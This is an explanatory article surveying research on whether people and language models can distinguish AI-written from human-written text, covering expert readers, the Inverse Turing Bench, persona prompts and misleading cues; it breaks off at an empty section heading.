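Most readers are no better at identifying AI in polished prose than in chat. *Can Humans Tell?*, an April 2026 study of news, collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people on short fragments by humans and language models. Participants' ratings of the likely source differed by an average of only 0.04 standard deviations between the two kinds of text. With that many judgments, a true difference of more than about 0.12 is unlikely, so this is stronger evidence than a typical null result. Some of the models were small enough to run on a good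 home computer.

In the same study, people who said they were more familiar with fake news judged the source more accurately. The correlation was 0.35, so familiarity accounts for about 12% of the variation in accuracy.

Knowing the subject of a text has not helped much either. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study in which 63 university lecturers read excerpts in the style of German academic theses and recognised 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones. In another study, 45 psychologists and psychotherapists read advice to people who had written to a newspaper about their mental health, and could not tell whether AI or an expert had written it. Eight surgeons and trainees failed to tell AI from human personal statements for spine surgery training, though a study that small could easily miss a real difference.

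Earlier experiments gave similar results for more personal writing. Across six experiments with 4,600 participants, people correctly judged whether AI wrote a self-introduction 50–52% of the time, according to the literature review in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026). For poems, accuracy was 46.6%, and readers rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty.

Readers have done somewhat better with moral arguments. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) asked people to read justifications for moral and non-moral choices and say whether a human or a language model had written each one. Accuracy was consistently above chance but below 75%. Typos, answer length and words such as "I" influenced people's judgments, as did talk of costs and benefits, such as how many lives a choice would save.

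Participants in that study also agreed less with a justification when they believed an AI had written it, regardless of who actually wrote it. The influence may run both ways, since a reader who dislikes an argument may be quicker to attribute it to an AI.

### Readers who are almost always right

The main exception to these poor results is *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025). The researchers collected 150 non-fiction articles from eight American publications, such as *National Geographic* and *The Wall Street Journal*, and had language models write another 150 with the same titles and similar lengths. All the articles had fewer than about 1,000 words. For each one, a paid reader judged whether AI had written it, rated their confidence, highlighted the clues and explained the decision in a paragraph.

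At first, five people read 60 of the articles. Four of them did not use language models for writing, or at all. These four flagged 57% of the AI articles as AI-generated but also 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. Their confidence still averaged 4 out of 5. The fifth edited AI-generated text every day and was almost always right.

Russell and colleagues then looked for more people like the fifth. They recruited ten who often used language models and had worked as editors or writers, and gave them five of the articles that the first group had found hardest. Five of the ten got at least four right and then read the rest of the 60 articles. Four of those reached the required 90% accuracy and joined the original reader as the five "experts" who judged all 300 articles.

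The table shows the share of AI articles that the experts recognised in each round of 60. The average is of their individual scores, and the majority verdict is the one that at least three of the five experts gave.

| AI articles by | Average reader | Weakest reader | Strongest reader | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 87% | 97% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
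| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 95% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| o1-pro | 79% | 17% | 100% | 97% |
| o1-pro, humanised | 74% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The majority was right about 299 of 300 articles, missing one AI article and never flagging a human one. Because the sample included only 150 human articles, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 2.4%. Only one of the commercial detectors in the comparison did about as well.

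Individual readers were less reliable, with detection rates from 59% to 97% and false-positive rates from 1% to 12% over all five rounds. A majority vote removes many of these errors if the readers make them independently. For example, if each of five readers misjudges 10% of articles, three or more will be wrong on just under 1% of them. Each reader earned $2 per article, so a vote cost $10. That may be a reasonable price before accusing a student of cheating, but not for checking every post on a forum.

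### What the experts noticed

The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36% and grammar or punctuation in 25%. They recognised specific words that the models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial", while the weaker readers suspected any unusual or elaborate word. The human articles had more small errors than the AI ones, but the weaker readers expected the opposite. They also tended to attribute anything in a neutral tone to AI, which led them to mistake many human writers for AI.

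Some clues depended on the article as a whole. In AI articles, every quoted expert might speak in the same formal way, or the ending might be vaguely optimistic. About two thirds of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude included someone called Emily or Sarah, though only one of the five readers noticed the names. The readers paid attention to different things, which helps explain why the vote worked so well.

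Having a model paraphrase the AI articles made almost no difference to the experts. They were less sure about humanised articles, which are written to avoid the usual signs of AI, and gave the lowest possible confidence in 15% of their verdicts on them. Four of the five experts still recognised at least 87% of the humanised articles. The fifth, whose detection rate had already dropped to 17% on o1-pro's ordinary articles, missed all the humanised ones. This expert had come to treat contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used both.

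Familiarity with one company's models did not always carry over to another's. One expert who had never used Claude recognised only 80% of its articles and wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in that round, but three others with no experience of Claude recognised nearly all of its articles. All of these models date from 2024, so the particular words and names may be of little use for identifying current ones.

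### Why experience helped with articles but not with chat

In the five-minute live experiments, frequent chatbot use did not predict accuracy. It also made no difference for Rathi and colleagues' readers, who read finished texts like the expert readers did. Something other than the lack of live questioning must therefore explain the contrast with the expert readers.

One likely reason is that frequent users do very different things with chatbots. One of the four weak readers in the first group worked in finance and operations and used language models every day, but not for writing. An editor who corrects AI prose all week gets practice at noticing its patterns, but someone who asks a chatbot for recipes may not. Participants in the chat experiments reported how often they used chatbots, which does not distinguish between these uses.

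Selection also matters, because Russell and colleagues recruited ten experienced editors and writers and kept only the four who scored well. Luck can't explain those scores, since the four went on to do well on 240 new articles, apart from the reader who misjudged o1-pro's articles. But their results show how well the best readers can do, while a correlation across all participants shows how much an average heavy user gains. Both findings can be true if heavy use produces a few excellent readers and leaves many others no better.

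An article also offers much more text than a short chat, though this probably explains only part of the difference. Suppose an article has ten times as much text as one person's side of a chat, and each stretch of text adds independent evidence. Sensitivity then grows with the square root of the amount of text, so a d' of 0.34 for a chat would become about 1.1 for an article, and an unbiased reader would be right about 70% of the time. The actual gain from length should be smaller, because stretches of text repeat the same clues. The experts' average rates, 87% detection and 6% false positives, correspond to a d' of about 2.7.

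The kind of writing may matter more. Many of the experts' clues come from features such as quoted sources and concluding paragraphs, which a chat about someone's day doesn't have. Professional articles also follow shared conventions, so a strange choice stands out. Russell and colleagues make no claims about social media posts, to which their experts' skill may not transfer.

The AI witnesses that were hardest to identify in the live chats also had a persona prompt, whereas most of the articles were in the model's usual style. The humanised articles are the closest equivalent to a persona. The average detection rate for these fell to 74%, largely because one reader took informal language as a sign of a human author, as many interrogators had. The other four experts did well, so this kind of disguise doesn't fool every reader, at least over the length of an article.

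Some evidence suggests that experience can help with shorter texts too. Zhang and colleagues gave their three language tasks to 33 AI experts, who recognised AI responses more often than other people did and human responses about as often. A direct test would be to give chat transcripts with persona-prompted witnesses to readers like those Russell and colleagues studied, including heavy users who fail the entrance test.

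### Readers who have had no warning

Everyone in these experiments knew that AI might have written what they were reading, because the researchers asked them about it. Outside an experiment, the possibility may not occur to a reader. Being alerted to it probably leads people to answer "AI" on weaker evidence, so they catch more AI texts but also mistake more human texts for AI. It may also make them read more closely, which could help them tell the two apart. Accuracy among alerted readers is therefore not a good estimate of how often other readers notice an AI.

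*Is This Book AI-Generated?* examines Amazon reviews in which readers say, without being asked, that they think an AI wrote the book. The sample includes books about AI and machine learning, whose readers are more likely than most readers to use language models every day.

A review of this kind shows that at least one reader suspected AI without being asked by a researcher, but not that the reader was right. The paper doesn't establish whether these reviewers recognise AI text, wrongly accuse human authors, or do some of each. To calculate a detection rate, researchers would need to know which books an AI wrote and how many people had read them. They would also need the number of accusations against human-written books, because a reader who assumes every dull book is by an AI will sometimes be right.

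An absence of complaints is even harder to interpret, because readers may keep their suspicions to themselves. Suppose 1,000 people read an AI-written post and 300 of them suspect it. If each suspicious reader has a 1 in 100 chance of saying so publicly, there is a 5% chance that nobody complains, but if each has a 1 in 1,000 chance, that rises to 74%.

A better measurement would mix human and AI posts of known origin, show them to people who have not been warned about AI, and then ask everyone the same neutral question about what they noticed. Asking about both kinds of post would give a false-positive rate as well as a detection rate. The experiment would end for each reader once AI was mentioned, because they would then be looking for it.

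## How well language models identify AI in conversation

People can paste a conversation into a chatbot and ask whether the other party is human. The best language models have been much better at this than most people, at least when they could compare an AI with a human. Many other models do no better than chance, and even the best ones often mistake an AI for a human when it has been given a persona prompt.

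### The inverted Turing test

Watt, who proposed the inverted Turing test in 1996, was interested in "naive psychology", the everyday ability to attribute thoughts and feelings to oneself and others. Hager and colleagues explain that a machine passes the test if it distinguishes humans from machines as well as human judges do, because this would suggest that it understands the difference in much the same way. Watt thought a machine that did better than people might have a different kind of intelligence from ours.

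Equal accuracy is weak evidence of similar understanding, because two judges can be right equally often about different cases. For example, a person might recognise crude chatbots but miss a good persona, while a program gets the same score by doing the opposite. Comparing their verdicts case by case would be a better test. Hager and colleagues also question whether the test measures an understanding of minds at all, because GPTZero, a much simpler statistical detector, outperformed every language model they tried.

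### What the model reads and what it answers

Hager and colleagues built their benchmark, Inverse Turing Bench, from Jones and Bergen's five-minute three-party games, keeping 557 pairs of transcripts after they removed the shorter conversations. The model being tested reads both transcripts in a pair, labelled A and B. The researchers tell it that exactly one witness is human, that the AI is highly advanced and that the differences may be subtle. They also tell it to ignore the interrogator's side and judge only the witness. The model must answer "A" or "B" without explanation, and it sees no solved examples beforehand. Anyone can submit another judge's answers for the same pairs to a public leaderboard.

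*HAL* (2026), a project on making language models more human-like, also asked a model to pick the human in each of the same 557 pairs and write three to five statements that had helped it decide. This produced 2,735 statements, many of them redundant. The project aimed to collect descriptions of what makes a conversation seem human, and it used the accuracy of the verdicts as a rough guide to the quality of the reasons. A model can pick the human correctly and still give a poor reason, so a chatbot's explanation of its verdict is worth checking against the conversation.

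### Results on the benchmark

The table gives accuracy on the 557 pairs. Several models can reason more or less before they answer, and the table uses each model's best setting.

| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPTZero (detector) | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 67.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 60.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 57.5% |
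| GPT-5.4 mini | 55.1% |
| Human interrogators | 54.6% |
| GPT-4 | 48.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 (35b) | 45.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 39.9% |

With 557 pairs, the margin of error is about plus or minus 3 to 4 percentage points. The small gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 may be chance, but both were clearly better than the human interrogators. The results for GPT-4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are consistent with guessing. GPT-3.5 did worse than chance, since random guessing would almost never get as few as 222 of 557 pairs right. It must have used some difference between the humans and the AIs but interpreted it backwards, like the students who read Jones and Bergen's earlier transcripts.

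The human score comes from people who took part in the conversations, whereas the models only read the finished text. In Rathi and colleagues' study, people were less accurate when they read a conversation without being able to ask questions, so the models' lead over human readers might be even larger. However, the benchmark has no score for human readers, and the expert readers of magazine articles show that some people can do much better than average.

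Newer and larger models mostly did better, but more reasoning did not reliably help. Claude Opus 4.6 got only two more pairs right at its highest reasoning setting than with reasoning off. GPT-5.4 got 21 more right at its high setting than at its low one, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 27 fewer right at its highest setting than with reasoning off.

The models' accuracy didn't rise steadily with conversation length. When Hager and colleagues grouped the pairs by length, Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy ranged from 59% to 86% across the groups, and GPT-5.5's from 72% to 88%. Few conversations were very long, and the mix of witnesses may have differed between groups, so extra messages may still help.

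### What other programs found in the same transcripts

The researchers trained two simple classifiers on some of the pairs and tested them on the rest to see whether the transcripts contained patterns a program could learn. One was given only how often the witnesses used each word and was right 47% of the time. The other, a small language model called DistilBERT, was given the full dialogues and was right 78% of the time, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6.

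DistilBERT's score shows that the dialogues contain clues to which witness was the AI, and that most interrogators did not use them. But DistilBERT had an advantage over the other models because it was trained on hundreds of pairs labelled with the correct answers. About half the AI witnesses also shared one persona, so the classifier could have learned to recognise that persona and might do much worse with a new one.

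Without training on these pairs, GPTZero was 89% accurate when given only the witnesses' words. Its accuracy fell to 86% when the researchers also included the interrogator's words, which are human in both transcripts. An older detector, DetectGPT, was right only 46% of the time.

### Personas and ELIZA

The overall scores do not show the large difference between the 271 pairs that include a witness with a persona prompt and the 286 that do not.

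| Judge | Without persona | With persona |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.8% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.4% | 57.6% |
| Human interrogators | 68.5% | 39.9% |

Claude Opus 4.6 made 12 mistakes on pairs without a persona and 111 on pairs with one, about nine tenths of its total. It was right on 59% of the persona pairs (95% interval about 53% to 65%), which is better than guessing, whereas people did worse than guessing on the same pairs. But 59% accuracy is of little use to someone who needs to know whether a particular stranger is human.

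The persona, which makes the AI terse and casual, lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 by more percentage points than it lowered the human interrogators' accuracy. This may be because these models, like many people, expect an AI to write in the usual assistant style, with long, polished answers, and have much less evidence to judge by without it.

GPTZero was about as accurate with the persona as without it. It did poorly on ELIZA, which the two language models identified every time. GPTZero was right in 59% of the ELIZA pairs, which is compatible with guessing because there were only 61 pairs. Hager and colleagues conclude that GPTZero is more of a language-model detector than an AI detector. ELIZA's template replies lack the statistical patterns GPTZero relies on, but anyone who follows the conversation can see that the answers make little sense.

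On pairs without ELIZA, GPTZero was right about 93% of the time. A combined judge that used Claude Opus 4.6's verdict for ELIZA and GPTZero's for everything else would have been right on about 94% of all pairs. A real combined judge would first have to work out which verdict to trust, and Hager and colleagues leave whether combining the two methods works in practice to future research.

People are unlikely to encounter ELIZA today, but the result matters for other systems that GPTZero's developers did not plan for. A new kind of chatbot could produce text with unfamiliar statistical patterns and still make mistakes that a careful reader would notice.

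### Newer judges and older witnesses

Hager and colleagues point out that the best judges are newer than the witnesses they judged. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 came out in 2026, while the newest witness, GPT-4.5, came out in February 2025. The judges may have seen a lot of text by these witnesses during training, so their accuracy may not carry over to AI witnesses of their own generation.

Exposure of this kind can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen 3.6 are also newer than all the witnesses but were right less than half the time. Such exposure may still help a larger model that can make better use of it.

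The judges' training data could also have included the transcripts, which Jones and Bergen released in 2025. But if Claude Opus 4.6 had memorised which witnesses were human, it should have been as accurate on the persona pairs as on the others. It was much less accurate on the persona pairs, which suggests that it was mostly judging the text.

A fairer test would pair judges with models of the same generation. Zhao and colleagues did this with short written answers, having GPT-4 judge answers by GPT-4 and GPT-5 judge answers by GPT-5. Doing the same for conversations would require new games with current models as witnesses. Those games should also use several personas, since this benchmark has only one.

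The benchmark may be easier than ordinary use because the interrogators were trying to expose an AI. Their transcripts probably contain more useful evidence than an everyday chat in which nobody suspects an AI.

### The Turing Hotel

Di Maio and colleagues tested models as judges in live group chats. In their experiment, the Turing Hotel, both people and AIs had to identify which participants were human. A program ran the chat rooms, replaced everyone's names with letters, and did not reveal how many humans were in each room.

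The AIs were 46.9% accurate, well below the people's 72%. They tended to label too many participants as human, and their accuracy was similar whichever model they were judging. How good 46.9% is depends on the paper's definition of accuracy, which is unclear. If a correct answer had to name every human and no AI, the AIs did far better than guessing, but if the figure counts verdicts on individual participants, they were wrong slightly more often than right. People did better than the AIs under either definition.

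The models in the Turing Hotel test had between about 7 and 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), which is small by current standards. The larger Qwen 3.6 also did worse than chance on Hager and colleagues' benchmark, even though it could compare two full transcripts. The poor result in the Turing Hotel is therefore unsurprising, and it doesn't show how a stronger model would do in the same rooms.

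The AIs' prompts also gave them little help. The examples in the paper do not mention the game. One tells the AI that it is lazy, and another gives it the character of a 62-year-old librarian. The AIs learned their task only from the program that ran the rooms. In the rooms, they mostly read text by other AIs, because the AIs sent about 3.5 times as many messages as the humans, whose messages averaged only five words.

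### Why models can do much worse than on the benchmark

Agarwal (2026), in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, also reported poor results, with seven chatbots identifying just three AI participants across 98 tests.

Inverse Turing Bench shows a model two witnesses at a time, and the model can't call both human. A model could therefore do well on it even if it would call nearly every partner human, and so miss nearly every AI, when judging them one at a time. Claude Opus 4.6's score of 78% measures how well it ranks two witnesses, but not how often it would flag an AI that it judged alone.

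Judging witnesses one at a time instead of in pairs would reduce accuracy much less than a tendency to call almost every AI human. The bell-curve model projects that an unbiased judge with Claude Opus 4.6's ability would be right about 89% of the time on single witnesses without a persona, compared with 96% on pairs. For witnesses with a persona, accuracy would fall from 59% to about 56%. GPTZero's measured drop, from 89% on pairs to 77% on single dialogues, is of a similar size.

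A judge with the same ability would need a response bias (c) of about 2 to flag only 3% of the persona witnesses. That is a stronger bias towards "human" than Judge B's 1.61 in the invented example. Such a judge would also flag only about 1% of real people, so it would call almost everyone human regardless of the evidence.

Some models lean strongly towards one answer. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested nine AI models on spoken dialogues, one at a time. Their average accuracy was 45%, compared with 73% for people, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%. Several models labelled most of the dialogues human, while SeaLLMs-Audio tended to label them AI. Judging voices is a different task from judging text, so the accuracy figures may not carry over. Still, the study shows that the default answer can depend on the model, and a person who asks only one chatbot can't tell which way it leans.

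In an older text-based study, Rathi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judge single transcripts, and both scored below chance overall. They called the most convincing GPT-4 witness human more often than they did real humans. A bias towards "human" alone can't produce this pattern, so these judges must also have misread the evidence, as GPT-3.5 later did on the benchmark's pairs.

It is harder to assess whether models identify AI better when they take part in a conversation than when they read a transcript. A model that asks its own questions could follow up on a suspicious answer, which ought to help, but it might also ask worse questions than a person would. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026), a model questions its partner live, but it has to decide whether the partner is the same type of model as itself, not whether it is human. The AIs in the Turing Hotel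 could also ask questions, but there was no comparison group of similar models that only read the transcripts, so the effect of taking part is unknown.

The large differences between studies most likely come from a combination of weaker judges, better-disguised witnesses and a default answer of "human". Researchers could check how much the default matters by giving the same models each of the benchmark's 1,114 transcripts separately. This would give a detection rate and a false-positive rate for each model, and comparing these with the existing scores on pairs would show how much of any drop came from bias.

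The bicycle seller needs a verdict on a single conversation. The seller could give the chatbot an old chat with a friend for comparison and ask which of the two partners is the AI, but the chatbot would have to pick one even if both were human. The researchers could force a choice in the benchmark because they knew that every pair contained exactly one AI.

### Whether models notice without being asked

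In the benchmark and the Turing Hotel, the models were given the task of telling humans from AIs. A model that handles messages on someone's behalf usually has a different job. For example, a seller's AI assistant might negotiate with buyers, and the seller may want it to mention that a buyer seems to be a bot. Hager and colleagues expect the ability to tell humans from AIs to become more important as AI systems deal with both on their own.

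High accuracy on the benchmark doesn't show that a model would notice it was negotiating with an AI. A model that can identify an AI when asked might never consider the question while discussing a price. It might also suspect an AI and keep negotiating as usual, because nobody has told it that the difference matters.

Researchers could study unprompted recognition of AI more easily in models than in people, who can't forget the question once asked. They can copy a model's conversation at any point, ask one copy what kind of partner it has, and let the other continue without the question. If the first copy answers correctly and the second never raises the subject or changes its behaviour, the model can recognise an AI but doesn't act on that unprompted. The test would also need human partners, to measure how often the model mistakes a person for an AI.

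## Why human and model judges make mistakes

A judge can fail because the text contains too little information about whether a human or an AI wrote it, or because the judge doesn't use that information well. Some experiments also gave the same kind of text to a simple statistical program trained on labelled examples. The program usually did very well, so most of the known failures are at least partly due to judges missing or misusing information that was in the text.

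### People, GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the same kind of text

Zhao and colleagues tested how well people, language models and a statistical program could tell AI from human writing in short answers. The answers came from the Strange Stories test, in which readers explain why a character in a brief story behaved as they did, for example by lying or being ironic. The researchers paired each AI answer with a human answer to the same story, and used only correct answers so that judges could not identify a writer by a mistake about the story. They had 119 pairs with GPT-4 answers and 120 with GPT-5 answers, and did not tell either model to sound human.

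In the study, 3,824 people each judged one pair of answers. Some had to find the AI answer and others the human answer, and all then explained their choice. GPT-4 and GPT-5 each judged the pairs that contained its own answers, as many times as people had judged them.

The statistical program weighed 12 features, including length, typos, punctuation and repetition. It sorted 98.3% of the GPT-4 pairs and 92.5% of the GPT-5 pairs correctly. The researchers took these features from the explanations that human and AI judges gave, so the judges had together named enough clues to sort almost all the pairs correctly. Unlike the judges, the program could learn from labelled pairs how much each feature mattered and whether it suggested a human or an AI.

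| Judge | Answers by | Looking for | d' | Share right (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | AI | 1.36 | 77% |
| People | GPT-4 | Human | 1.10 | 72% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | AI | 0.79 | 65% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Human | −1.11 | 28% |
| People | GPT-5 | AI | 0.77 | 65% |
| People | GPT-5 | Human | 0.27 | 55% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | AI | 2.09 | 91% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | Human | 2.01 | 90% |

These d' values are on a different scale from those for two-party tests, for two reasons. Zhao and colleagues did not divide by √2, the usual adjustment for the advantage of comparing two answers directly. They also calculated d' separately for each pair, from only four judgments in each order of presentation. When every judgment is right, the correction for extreme rates changes 100% to 90% (4.5/5) and 0% to 10%, so d' cannot exceed z(90%) − z(10%), or about 2.56. GPT-5 came close to this limit. The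 percentages in the last column allow for the limit, but they are calculated from d' and could be wrong by a few points.

Without any labelled examples, GPT-5 judged nearly as well as the statistical program. People did much worse, and their accuracy was about 15 points lower on GPT-5's answers than on GPT-4's, while the program's was only 6 points lower. GPT-5's answers still contained most of the information that could identify their source, but people used less of it. The researchers also collected new human answers for the second comparison, which could explain part of the change.

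A program can easily measure a small but consistent difference in the amount of punctuation that a reader may never notice, so the program's high accuracy doesn't mean that the clues were easy to see.

### How the judges used the clues

GPT-4's answers were longer and more repetitive than the human ones, and had fewer typos. Length was the most useful clue, and human judges mostly used it correctly. GPT-5's answers did not differ much from human ones in length, so punctuation and typos became more important clues. GPT-5 used more punctuation than people did and made fewer typos. Human judges still gave considerable weight to length and made little use of punctuation or typos.

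Zhao and colleagues suggest that people were applying habits they had learned from older models. People who used chatbots at least a few times a week were better at finding GPT-5's answers, and relied on punctuation and typos instead of length. This only partly supports the explanation, because frequent users did no better when they had to find the human answer. Frequent use had also made no difference with GPT-4's answers, where length was still a good clue.

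As a judge, GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer whether it was looking for the AI or the human. This is why it did better than chance on one task and much worse on the other.

GPT-4 also tended to choose whichever answer came first. Its bias scores (c) of −0.72 and −0.37 imply that it chose the first answer nearly four times in five when looking for the AI, and nearly two times in three when looking for the human. GPT-5 had no such bias when looking for the AI. To check a chatbot for this bias, a user can swap the two conversations being compared and ask again in a new chat. If the chatbot picks whichever conversation comes first both times, its answers contradict each other and neither can be relied on.

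### Good verdicts with poor explanations

The researchers also checked whether judges' explanations matched their choices, by comparing the features that predicted a judge's choices with the features the judge mentioned. A score of 1 means that the explanations gave every feature the same weight and direction as the choices did, and 0 means no relation. People scored 0.64 and 0.62 on the two tasks with GPT-4's answers. GPT-4 scored 0.10 and 0.18, and GPT-5 scored 0.30 on both tasks, significantly below people who judged the same answers.

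GPT-5 often named features that did predict its choices, but it got the direction of some wrong. For example, it wrote that detail, an analytical tone and easy readability suggested AI, when it was more likely to choose answers with these qualities as human. Someone who learns to detect AI from a chatbot's explanations could therefore learn some of the clues backwards.

A model judge's explanation may not give the actual reasons for its decision, which limits what researchers can learn from reading it. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) searches model judges' explanations for words about personal voice, specific detail and uncertainty, and compares how often they occur when the judge catches an AI text and when it misses one. This comparison can show which reasons accompany mistakes, but not that they caused them.

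### The same failure in live group chat

Short answers to a story are very different from a conversation, but *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* found an even larger gap in live chat between the information available to judges and their use of it. The study put 786 people into groups of three to work on a creative, ethical or analytical task. They weren't told beforehand that some of their teammates were AI. Afterwards, they labelled 32% of the AI teammates as AI, but also 28% of the human ones, which gives a d' of 0.12 (95% interval −0.01 to 0.26).

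A statistical program that used features of the chats did far better in groups of two humans and one AI. Its AUROC was 0.983, and it correctly picked out the AI in 95% of the groups, compared with 33% for guessing. Removing the timing of messages made no real difference, so the program could identify the AI from the words alone. However, like DistilBERT, it had the advantage of being trained on labelled chats with the same kind of AI.

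People were slightly more suspicious of teammates who replied quickly, but in the mixed groups speed did not reliably indicate whether a teammate was an AI. They took a conversational style as a sign of a human, but the more conversational teammates were much more likely to be AI. The AI also used a wider vocabulary, a more positive tone and fewer function words (such as "the" and "of") than humans did, but these differences had little or no detectable influence on people's verdicts.

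The participants rated the AIs as slightly less human than the human teammates. On a seven-point scale of how human each teammate seemed, the AIs averaged 5.10 and the humans 5.40, a small but statistically significant gap. Perhaps the participants sensed a difference, but too faintly to change their answer to a direct question.

The paper also concludes that participants were all poor at telling AI from human teammates, with no skilled minority. The evidence for this is weak because each person judged only two teammates. Even an excellent judge could easily get one wrong, and a guesser will often get both right.

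### Misleading cues

*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) examined in detail which cues mislead people. It used short self-descriptions like those on Airbnb, a dating site or a site for freelance workers. Half were real, and the rest came from versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 trained on real profiles. In the three main experiments, people judged 50–52% of the self-descriptions correctly, as mentioned earlier. Their verdicts agreed slightly more often than they would by chance, which suggests that they shared some wrong ideas.

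The researchers then compared the features that made people suspect AI with the features that AI profiles actually had. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means the feature makes "AI" more likely, and a ratio below 1 means the feature makes it less likely.

| Feature of the profile | People call it AI | It is AI |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive content | 1.08 | 1.47 |
| Nonsensical content | 1.11 | 1.23 |
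| Grammatical problems | 1.05 | 0.85 |
| Long words | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| Contractions, such as "don't" | 0.95 | 1.13 |
| First-person pronouns | 0.93 | 0.99 (no clear link) |
| Family words | 0.91 | 1.01 (no clear link) |

People correctly took repetition and nonsense as signs of AI but gave them too little weight. They drew the opposite of the correct conclusion from grammatical problems, long words and contractions. First-person pronouns and talk of family made a profile seem human but did not indicate whether a person or an AI had written it.

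Other workers, who only marked profiles as repetitive, nonsensical or ungrammatical, provided more useful evidence than people who tried to identify the AI. A program that labelled a profile AI if at least a third of its raters found it repetitive or nonsensical was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for direct judgments. The comparison slightly favours the program because it combined the opinions of two or three raters. Still, it suggests that people noticed some of the right cues but gave more weight to worse ones.

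Jakesch and colleagues also tested whether AI profiles selected to match these expectations would pass as human. In three further experiments, people judged 65.7% of them to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that humans had written. This is strong evidence that the cues affect judgments, because the researchers used them to predict how new readers would respond. But a program given the cues predicted individual verdicts correctly only 57.6% of the time, so most of the variation between verdicts had other causes.

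### Whether the same cues mislead people about newer models

No study seems to have repeated this whole comparison with models from 2025 or 2026, but partial evidence suggests that some cues now point the other way. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), citing earlier research, reports that AI writing typically contains few first-person pronouns and contractions. The expert readers in Russell and colleagues' study likewise found that AI articles rarely contained contractions or slang unless the model had tried to make them sound human.

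The belief that contractions suggest a human was wrong about the profiles Jakesch and colleagues studied but is often right about the ordinary prose of an assistant such as ChatGPT, probably because the models had different examples to follow. Jakesch and colleagues' models had learned from informal profiles and used even more contractions than the real ones did, whereas ChatGPT writes more formally by default. The belief also fails when an assistant is given a persona that writes casually.

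Typos can also mislead judges. They were a valid sign of a human in Zhao and colleagues' pairs, where the AI was not pretending to be anyone. They are much weaker evidence in a Turing test or a fraud, where someone may have told the AI to write carelessly. Perfect spelling might also come from a person who writes carefully or uses autocorrect.

Emotion is another cue that people still trust. In *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (2026), readers of health advice often took emotion as a sign that a human had written it. But a language model can easily write that it is sorry to hear about someone's diagnosis, so sympathetic wording is weak evidence that a human wrote it. The study also describes mistaken ideas about grammar similar to those Jakesch and colleagues found.

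### Expecting AI to sound formal

Many of these mistakes come from expecting AI to write like an official document. *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* found that people expected AI texts to resemble administrative or scientific writing, and human texts to be more readable and closer to spontaneous speech or storytelling. These expectations helped people recognize stiff AI texts, but also led them to mistake formal human writing for AI.

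Language models can have the same bias. Laubrock tested six fairly small models on German chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries. For the chat messages, most of the models with post-training (the further training that turns a language model into an assistant) treated long words, nouns, adjectives and difficult sentences as signs of AI. But the AI messages used more verbs and a more varied vocabulary than the students' messages.

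Because these models were open to inspection, Laubrock could check whether their internal activity differed between human and AI texts. A small classifier using this activity separated the two well, with a median d' of 1.35 for the chat messages and 2.66 for the newspaper articles. The models did not use this information correctly in their own answers, which were mostly close to chance and in several cases clearly worse. After post-training, Qwen3 8B had a d' of −1.01 on the newspaper articles.

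On average, post-training made models worse at recognising AI assistants, lowering d' by 0.34 (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56), although the effect varied between models and types of text. Training a model to be a helpful assistant may involve hardly any practice at judging who wrote a text, so it would do little to correct a wrong idea about how AI writes.

Larger models can fail on the same material in a simpler way, by not recognizing their own messages as AI. Laubrock asked four commercial models to judge the AI chat messages, including the two that had written them, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. However the question was worded, GPT-5.4 called at most 7% of its own messages AI, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%. The messages did contain usable clues, since people who judged them in a separate experiment reached an AUROC of 0.82.

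### Confidence

People's confidence is often a poor guide to whether their verdicts are right. In the feedback experiment in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, participants who were never told whether they were right made the most errors when they felt most confident. Readers may feel sure only because a text closely matches their idea of how AI or humans write. If that idea is wrong, they will be most confident in their mistakes about the texts that match it best.

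Some models' confidence was more informative than their verdicts. Claude Opus 4.6 called nearly all of Laubrock's messages human, but it was usually less confident about the AI ones. Its confidence ratings separated the two kinds with an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the wording of the question. Its main problem was therefore a strong bias towards answering "human". GPT-5.4's ratings were less useful, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.73. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini's ratings tended to rank the two kinds in the wrong order, with an AUROC of 0.20 to 0.34.

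A single rating is hard to interpret even when ratings are informative on average. If Claude Opus 4.6 rates a bicycle buyer as 80% likely to be human, the seller needs to know what ratings it usually gives real people. The seller could get some idea by asking it to rate several old chats with people they know.

### Real people mistaken for AI

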